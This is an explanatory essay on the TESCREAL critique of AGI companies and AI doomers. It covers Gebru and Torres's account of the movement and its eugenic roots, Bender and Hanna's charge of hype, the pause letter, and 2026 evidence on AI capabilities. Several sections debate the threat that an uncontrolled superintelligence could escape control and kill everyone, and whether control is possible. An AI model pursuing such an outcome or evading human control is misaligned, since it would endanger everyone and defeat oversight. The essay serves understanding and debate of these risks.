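# The TESCREAL critique of AGI companies and AI doomers

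## Who is arguing, and what TESCREAL stands for

TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven beliefs and communities that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat as one movement. They argue that this movement started the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do. They also argue that the movement includes both the companies in the race and the "doomers" who warn that AGI could kill everyone.

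In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR web page summarizing their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and say that its builders use the language of safety to evade accountability. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AGI companies and AI doomers both exaggerate what the technology can do, a charge that overlaps with Gebru and Torres's but does not depend on it.

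### The critics

Gebru is known for her research on bias in algorithms and the data behind them. She co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when the company forced her out in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she wrote with Bender and others about the risks of ever larger language models. (Google said she resigned; Gebru says it fired her.) A year later she founded DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, to do AI research outside the large technology companies. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres in 2023, she said she had first heard effective altruists talk about saving humanity from AI more than ten years earlier. She thought the idea was ridiculous, but she could avoid these people while they were on the fringe of her field. Then companies with roots in their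 circles came to dominate the field's funding, and she felt that they were keeping her from doing her job.

Torres is a former member of the movement they criticize. They grew up in an evangelical family, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", as they told Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres dates their active membership from 2009 to 2019 and cites a survey that ranked them sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. They told Truthdig that they left because they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, found the population ethics behind longtermism weaker than its influence warranted, and were alarmed by the history of utopian movements that turned violent.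 Torres now calls themself an "ardent apostate". Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who thinks the acronym confuses more than it explains, remarks in *The TESCREAL Bungle* that the subject is personal for Torres. It plainly is, but that history also means Torres knows the texts and many of the people at first hand.

Bender teaches at the University of Washington. Hanna also worked at Google, and left to become DAIR's director of research. They host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which critiques the claims of AI "boosters", their word for people who promote AI, and in 2025 they published a book on the same theme, *The AI Con*. Neither of them coined the term TESCREAL, and their case against hype does not depend on whether the seven ideologies belong together.

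### Seven words

Gebru and Torres started using the acronym to save space, because while drafting their paper they kept having to list affiliations after people's names. Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects the singularity, knows the leading cosmist well, and helped found longtermism. His institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

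Transhumanism, the oldest of the seven, is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan, if necessary by becoming "posthuman". A posthuman is a radically altered successor to humans, such as a mind running on a computer. The biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and an organised movement followed in the late 1980s. Torres regards transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and the next three ideologies in the acronym as varieties of it.

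Extropianism is the libertarian variety. Its followers wanted intelligence, order and lifespan to expand without limit, and trusted free markets to bring this about. Globaia, in its guide to the paper's definitions, says Max More and Tom Morrow founded the movement in 1988, while Torres dates its rise to the early 1990s.

Singularitarians expect AI to surpass human intelligence, a moment they call the singularity, and they want to help bring it about. In the most influential version, an AI repeatedly improves itself and is soon as far above people in intelligence as people are above cockroaches. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has since become the best-known doomer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea in 2005.

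Cosmism has nineteenth-century Russian roots, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern form set out in Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, imagined people merging with machines, spreading to the stars and eventually engineering spacetime.

Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, not the school of Descartes and Leibniz, who took reason rather than the senses to be the main source of knowledge. Members of the community train themselves to notice biases and to reason with probabilities. Many of them concluded early on that AI would matter more than almost anything else.

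Effective altruism, or EA, applies a similar mindset to charity. William MacAskill, one of its founders, defines it as using "evidence and careful reasoning" to do the most good with a given unit of resources (quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022). The movement formed around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded in 2011.

Longtermism grew out of EA, and the word dates from 2017. MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future "is a key moral priority of our time". Torres explains the step from EA by comparing two numbers. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today, while one estimate puts the number of people who could live in the accessible universe at 10<sup>58</sup>, most of them digital. If the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, and every possible future person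 counts, the number of people in poverty today is negligible by comparison.

That arithmetic leads to a stronger doctrine than MacAskill's sentence does. Torres says longtermists believe that the value of an action depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. Brennan says they believe only that such effects are among the most important considerations in ethics, which many people could accept without wanting to colonise space. Brennan also treats cosmism and extropianism as near-synonyms, and associates extropianism with the space settlement that Torres assigns to cosmism. So the two sides define some of the acronym's terms differently. The list also includes both views and communities. Transhumanism and longtermism are views, while rationalism and EA are also communities with conferences, friendships and funders, and someone can take part for years without sharing the views of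 the most vocal members. Torres acknowledges this about EA, calling it a broad tent with many people who have little interest in AGI.

### Doomers, accelerationists and the missing letter

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Much of the press described a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow AI down, and accelerationists, who wanted to develop it quickly with little regulation. Torres responded with an essay in Truthdig, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, which remains their fullest account of the split.

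Accelerationists and doomers disagree about how likely AGI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), puts the chance at zero or near zero. Doomers think that if AGI arrives before anyone has worked out how to give it the right goals, it will kill everyone by default. The two camps therefore favour different policies. Yudkowsky wants a ban and other doomers want a pause, either of which only governments could enforce. Most accelerationists are libertarians who think such rules would merely delay the benefits. They favour releasing advanced systems openly because, they say, the best protection against a dangerous AGI would be a thousand good ones.

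E/acc also has its own philosophy, which Verdon developed under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. It starts from the thermodynamic idea that the universe moves toward disorder. Living things speed this up by using energy, the argument goes, intelligent ones speed it up more, and a capitalist civilisation spread across galaxies would speed it up most of all. Verdon concludes that people ought to go along with the process and build AGI as fast as they can. Torres objects that the physics is speculative and that the last step derives an "ought" from an "is". The movement's identity may come less from this theory than from its opposition to other movements. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, points out that e/acc is clear about what it opposes, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism (EA), and that its name is a jab at EA.

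Torres puts e/acc in the same bundle as the other ideologies because it aims for a similar future. Verdon wants a civilisation that captures the energy of whole galaxies. MacAskill has written that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and he uses this to make a moral case for settling space. Both want to use AGI to get there. Torres also quotes Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, as saying that the word for someone who is e/acc about everything except a few catastrophic technologies is "doomer". Yudkowsky began as an accelerationist, and his institute's first stated mission was to speed up the arrival of AI.

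When Gebru and Torres spoke at the Truthdig event, they half-seriously considered adding a letter to TESCREAL for e/acc. By the end of the year Torres had decided against it, arguing that e/acc no more needs its own letter than doomers need a "D". Torres sees both as variants of the TESCREAL movement, with doomers cautious about AGI and e/acc optimistic, and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres puts EA and accelerationism an inch apart and the field of AI ethics three feet away.

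Distance on the map represents how much people's visions of the far future differ. Their positions on what a legislature should do this year are nearly opposite, ranging from a ban on AGI to no regulation at all, and the camps are hostile to each other. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the preachers of "an apocalypse cult", according to Religion News Service. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and laid part of the blame on accelerationists. Torres would reply that the camps can fight like this and still belong to the same family.

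### How the word spread

The term appeared in a draft, talks and posts early in 2023, before *First Monday* published the paper "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence" in April 2024. By June 2023, Torres had reported in Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) that the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had used or looked into the term. Andreessen had for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", a rare case of someone adopting the label.

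By 2026 the word had spread well beyond AI ethics. *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that covers TESCREAL and features Bender, opened at the Sundance festival in January; Adams (2026), in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, called it the scariest film there. In October a Catholic magazine published *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, in which Sammons (2026) described the movement as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Scholars have also taken up the term. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, relies on Gebru and Torres for its account of the safety movement's origins. Torres has written an entry on TESCREAL for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. In May, Religion News Service described the entry as forthcoming, and its abstract has now been published. In November Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*,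 announced plans for an as yet unnamed anti-TESCREAL institute and hoped to win over the young progressives newly elected to Congress.

None of this makes the thesis true, and some philosophers are unimpressed by it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that do not fit. He attributed the lack of serious engagement with it to its authors' habit of using social media to attack people who disagree. Torres replied that the term is new and increasingly used, and that the movement is dangerous enough to justify being upset.

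### Companies, safety advocates and halt campaigners

Arguments about TESCREAL often go wrong because people use the same few names for different groups. Here, "the companies" are the firms building the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. "Safety advocates" are people who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, at universities, nonprofits and the companies themselves. "Halt campaigners" are safety advocates, such as Yudkowsky, who want to pause or ban development of the most advanced systems.

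The AGI companies and the AI doomers overlap. Former OpenAI researchers, many with EA ties, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety, and EA-linked backers helped fund it. Because of these ties, Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". In 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful systems, and he launched xAI the same year. Gebru saw this as the usual cycle, in which the same people warn of an apocalypse and then announce a company to prevent it.

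Most people who campaign to halt AGI don't go on to found a company. Brennan, who lives among Bay Area rationalists and effective altruists, has friends at Anthropic "who care deeply about the world going well" and also knows people who regard Anthropic as part of the problem. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to develop AGI first, rather than stopping them from developing it. That describes how Anthropic came about fairly well, but it describes someone lobbying to make the work illegal poorly. The abstract of Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, has the same problem. It describes the movement as believing that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control, but Yudkowsky demands that nobody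 build it now. Torres answers that the disagreement is about timing, and that those who say "not yet" still want the posthuman future that AGI is supposed to deliver.

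## Do the companies and the doomers share one ideology?

Gebru and Torres say the AGI companies and the doomers belong to one movement because they share a history, hold the same beliefs and want the same outcome. They add that the movement's origins in eugenics are still evident. The shared history is easy to document, but the other claims are true of some people on both sides and false of others. Torres's more recent writing also makes it harder to treat "doomers" as a single group.

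### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres begin by noting that AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, had in mind a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A system without feelings could meet OpenAI's definition but not theirs. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists both definitions and two others, one of which requires only a computer with the mental abilities of a well-educated person.

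Gebru and Torres argue that trying to build a system that can do everything creates a safety problem. Engineers test a product against its intended use. They can check a translation program's translations, for example, but they can't write an equivalent test for a system meant to do everything, because nobody has settled what people may use it for. One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

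To explain why well-funded people treat AGI as the obvious next step, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who paid for what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. According to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found that the seven ideologies share roots and members, a story that ends in paradise or doom, prejudices inherited from eugenics, and great influence backed by billionaires' money. They also argue that the word "safety" protects the companies, because a firm that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and accumulates power. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

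The testing argument doesn't depend on the rest of the paper, because a system with no defined use is hard to certify wherever its builders got the idea. The step from "AGI is ill-defined" to "ideology must explain it" is weaker, because money also explains a good deal. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Altman, Musk and others made OpenAI a non-profit so that it would face up to the dangers of machine intelligence, and its incentives changed once investors' money poured in. Ideology may explain why OpenAI exists, but it is less useful for explaining why Microsoft reportedly invested ten billion dollars in it.

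### From Galton to Goertzel

Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities and that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics meant encouraging the "fit" to have more children, and negative eugenics meant preventing the "unfit" from having any. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979. Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model.

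Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which raised the possibility of changing people within a single generation. Its supporters call it "liberal" eugenics, because parents and individuals would choose for themselves. Torres told Truthdig that the waves differ mainly in method, and that there are good arguments that a liberal programme would still end up restricting freedom.

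Julian Huxley is a link between eugenics and transhumanism. In a 1957 essay on transhumanism, he wrote that humanity could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity, a more ambitious aim than Galton's hope of improving the stock. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The transhumanists who organised in the late 1980s combined Huxley's aim with the methods of second-wave eugenics.

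Gebru already suspected a connection between eugenics and AGI, but she was surprised by how direct it was. While working on the paper, she read Pennachin and Goertzel's 2007 book and found that Goertzel wanted to build "transhuman AGI". He had taken the term AGI from his former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

### A common history, with other people in it

The personal and financial ties are the best-documented part of the case. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He also founded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. After the 2010 summit, DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at his mansion and secured early funding. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service. Open Philanthropy, the main effective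 altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million.

Anthropic's ties are even closer. It raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and later went to prison for fraud. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

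Other ties between the companies and the doomers are weak. Globaia's funding list includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory in an essay. They said it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and ignores the progressive wing of each. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times?* Torres replies in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that TESCREAL is a descriptive claim about which ideas produced a worldview, and that Hughes and Sennesh based their essay on a handful of social media posts, before Gebru and Torres had published anything on it. "Conspiracy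 theory" is a poor description of an argument that rests largely on published manifestos and known investments. But Hughes and Sennesh have a point about the left, since Torres says the core of the bundle is libertarian transhumanism, and a socialist who wants life extension for everyone has different politics from Thiel.

Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, objected, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Torres can point out that Yudkowsky hired Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, to work at his institute. That links the two founders, but it doesn't make the people who post on LessWrong today cosmists.

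Seth Lazar's objection, that the acronym leaves out other strands of AI's history, is harder to answer. Torres challenges him to explain the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) without mentioning all seven ideologies. Even if nobody can, Lazar could still be right, because a full explanation might need other strands too. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. The race also depended on deep-learning methods at least as much as on Yudkowsky's essays. Gebru herself told Truthdig that deep-learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been around for decades without belonging to the bundle, before their field merged with companies like DeepMind and OpenAI.

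### Whether they believe the same things

In the same essay, Torres describes an imaginary Silicon Valley party whose guests stand in for Altman, Musk, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others. The guests argue about whether AI should replace people or help them upload their minds. Torres calls their quarrels "the narcissism of small differences" because they all want superintelligence sooner or later and expect posthumans to spread through the universe.

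In *The TESCREAL Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI share premises an outsider would notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would see American politics. The peasant would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, because both think that citizens should elect their leaders and may criticise them. But Brennan objects that Torres infers from the shared premises of a debate what everyone in it believes. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

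Marc Andreessen is Brennan's main example of a bad fit. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. That account partly contradicts Brennan's own 2024 list of assumptions that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share, which included that the future will soon get very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars.

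Andreessen's own statements are inconclusive about whether he shares the TESCREAL ideology. In his manifesto he writes of "becoming fully human" (quoted in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, 2026), which seems at odds with wanting to leave humanity behind. He also once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, but the label came after "cyberpunk activist" and "embracer of variance", so he may have been joking (Torres, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, 2023).

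The table compares Altman, Andreessen and Yudkowsky with someone who gives to global health charities through effective altruism. A dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| | Expects superintelligence soon | Wants a posthuman future | Thinks extinction likely | Wants a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes: "unlimited intelligence" within the decade, as Globaia quotes him | Expects people to merge with machines and design their descendants | — | No: his company is trying to build it |
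| Andreessen | Unclear: Brennan told Religion News Service that he expects a change on the scale of the internet | Disputed | No: he calls believers in AI risk a "cult", as The Economist reports | No |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, unless governments stop it | Yes | Yes, if anyone builds it before solving alignment | Yes, until then |
| Global health donor | — | — | — | — |

The donor's row is empty because people can pay for malaria nets without holding a view on any of these questions. Torres agreed, in a "TESCREAL FAQ" posted around the time of Brennan's article, that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare, and don't care about AGI or longtermism, are not TESCREALists. Some of Brennan's readers welcomed the clarification but felt that Torres had often blurred this distinction before.

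It is also unclear how many people in the industry hold these beliefs. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader of the essay guessed that the figure was under 20 percent even among technology company employees. Neither cites a survey.

### Whether they want the same future

Torres now counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they believe that people ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming themselves or by building successors. Torres adds that Gebru may see it differently. This stricter test resolves the donor's case, but it makes all TESCREALists want a posthuman future by definition. It remains to be shown which people in the companies, and which of those who warn about them, pass the test.

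Yudkowsky, like the companies, wants superintelligence to be built. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, October 2025), Torres reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and argues that the book's title leaves out a qualification. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence before anyone can control it, but they want it built afterwards. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), confirms this in a footnote to a 2024 report, which says that never building such systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres's paraphrase, that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible, makes this condition sound like a formality. For people who think nobody is close to meeting it, the condition could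 mean a very long wait.

The review then distinguishes two kinds of human extinction. In terminal extinction, our species dies out, whether or not anything comes after it. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. A pandemic that killed everyone next year would be both. If people created digital successors and then gradually disappeared, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, and that readers who take "everyone dies" as a plea to save *Homo sapiens* have therefore misunderstood them.

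The evidence comes from Yudkowsky's interviews and conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism but was concerned that the replacement would not be better. In another exchange he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He also said that people don't face this choice. His willingness to make the trade is still startling from the best-known campaigner against human extinction, and Torres is right that buyers of the book would want to know about it.

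Some of the other quotations support less than Torres takes from them. Torres treats Yudkowsky's idea of clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park as a plan to eliminate them. But moving everyone off a planet doesn't require killing them, and Yudkowsky introduced the idea with "maybe". Shortly before, he had also said he saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without any upgrades to their brains. None of these remarks came from Soares.

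Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. This disagreement comes from an old philosophical question about whether a copy of someone's mind running on a computer is still that person. Brennan thinks a digital upload with their memories, personality and preferences could still be them, and that Torres is entitled to disagree. The two could therefore disagree about whether nobody or everybody had died in a world of uploaded people.

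The answer also affects how close Yudkowsky is to the accelerationists. Torres says Yudkowsky differs in only one significant way from Guillaume Verdon of e/acc, which is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to share human values so that people like him survive into the utopia. Verdon, by Torres's account, doesn't mind if superintelligence replaces people and keeps none of their values, so long as it is conscious and spreads through space. His movement declared on an early website that it had "no affinity for biological humans". Torres can fairly say that both men want a cosmos full of posthuman minds, but whether the people now alive get to see it is a large difference.

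Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but doesn't think anyone is close to building one. The two disagree about whether control is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem can be solved in principle, while Torres agrees with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteeing the safety of a system that keeps rewriting its own code to building a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban and points to the campaign group Stop AI, which demands one.

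The label "doomer" is an unreliable guide to what someone wants in the long run. Yudkowsky and Stop AI both currently want the companies to stop, but Yudkowsky shares a long-term goal with Altman that Stop AI's demand would permanently rule out.

### How much the eugenic past matters

Judging an idea by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society does not show whether longer lives would be good or a superintelligence would be dangerous. Gebru's remark that twentieth-century eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible has the same weakness, since most charities want that too.

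The paper's claim that the old prejudices are still widespread in the movement avoids the fallacy because it is about the present, and there is some evidence for it. Leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, prominent members ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system in which a candidate would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. In a conversation Torres quotes, Yudkowsky said that once enhanced children were possible, having an ordinary human child would be like deliberately having "a very crippled child".

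These examples show that contempt for people judged less able has existed among prominent members, and Cremer's suggests that it reached at least one formal procedure. They can't show how common it is. Torres told Truthdig that their first article in the series had catalogued some of the "more egregious and shocking instances", and we can't infer what is typical from a collection of the worst cases. The collection is also better evidence about the transhumanist circles of the 1990s and effective altruism than about everyone who has since come to fear AI. By Gebru's account, Bengio was outside the bundle until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and became a "full-blown" doomer. She takes this as a sign that the movement works like a religion, but he could equally be a scientist who changed his mind about a risk.

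Brennan thinks the dispute is more about facts than philosophy. Someone who believes that AI might wipe out humanity within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This explanation is incomplete, because longtermists also disagree with their critics about how much future people matter. But the fear of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism or on wanting to become posthuman. Torres rejects both and still expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone.

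## Do warnings of extinction spread hype and distract from present harm?

Bender and Hanna argue that doomers' warnings that AI may kill everyone advertise it as immensely powerful and draw attention away from the people automated systems are already hurting. Because they object to these effects, they would criticize the doomers even if none of the doomers wanted a posthuman future.

### The case in *The AI Con*

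Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* (2025) with the eighth of nine US Senate forums on AI, held in late 2023 by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and the answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes a guess look like a measurement. They would rather talk about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a theft, and Porcha Woodruff, who was held for eleven hours while eight months pregnant because of another false match. But the Senate scene is weaker evidence of distraction than it seems, because Schumer had set that forum aside for doomsday scenarios, and others in the series dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright.

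In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 podcast interview, Bender said that doomers and boosters hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". In her account, both say AI is real, imminent and inevitable, but doomers say it will kill us all and boosters say it will solve all our problems. She also criticized what she calls "citations to the future", in which a company excuses a product's faults by pointing to what a later version will do. She said nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by promising that a later model will get 50.

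Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what the sales talk hides. About 80 percent of the effort in building a machine-learning product is data work, much of it badly paid, and Amazon's "just walk out" shops relied on workers in India. Data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The number of computer-vision papers used in surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Bender argues that "AI" doesn't name any one technology, and that the label lets sellers use a chatbot's fluency to make unrelated products look credible.

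By May 2026 she was applying the argument to the companies' own warnings. She told the BBC that the warnings were "unsubstantiated claims of power" and that they steered attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### The pause letter

The quarrel became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

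"Stochastic Parrots" was the first source in the pause letter's notes. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded the following week in a statement published by the DAIR Institute. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that phrases like "powerful digital minds" trick people into imagining a sentient being behind machine-made text.

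They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' output, as TechCrunch reported in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (2023). They also wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. They thought people calling for a pause missed the point by treating the speed of development as the only thing open to choice.

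Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. This is a poor defence, because the sentence is about AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", which the cited researchers don't believe in. The institute more convincingly pointed out that it also recognised present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. The two sides were asking legislators for much the same thing on labelling and liability.

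### When one risk outweighs everything

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, has since made a more philosophical version of the complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Müller and Spielkamp argue that putting extinction first favours utilitarianism over moral theories on which nobody may trade away a basic right. The priority seems neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, an appearance they call the "illusion of neutrality". But once longtermists count everyone who might ever live, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. The calculation leaves out human dignity, which has no numerical value.

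That is a good objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp's other objection still applies, because the 1 percent would come from asking experts about something that has never happened, rather than from counting outcomes, as we can with coin tosses.

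The critics also point to funding. Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead Schumer's forums.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a similar case about the promise of AGI, calling it "the argument to end all other arguments". It cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people weren't going to coordinate to solve climate change anyway, which would leave AGI as the best hope. People who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fixes would work. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect as the promise of AGI, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

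All these critics rely on the claim that AI is less powerful than boosters and doomers say, the claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harm, or both. Evidence can test each claim.

### Is the power real?

Later evidence counts against the first claim. AI Now, summarising Bender and other scholars, wrote in 2025 that AI cannot create and can only rework what people have made. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The next month, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released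 AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. All three proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

Progress on software is equally fast. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

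Not all of these systems are separate and purpose-built, although Bender's article describes them that way. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations right in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues. AFP reported in October that an engineer had used the same model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

Bender may still be right that a language model only arranges the forms of words and that readers imagine the mind behind them. A proof is correct whether or not anything understood it, so the mathematical results can't prove her wrong. But they do show that some of those predictions about future AI have come true.

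The companies' warnings about their own products need checking one at a time. In April 2026, a month before Bender's remarks to the BBC, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. The warning reflected a real increase in ability, and it was also good publicity for a class of model Anthropic was about to sell.

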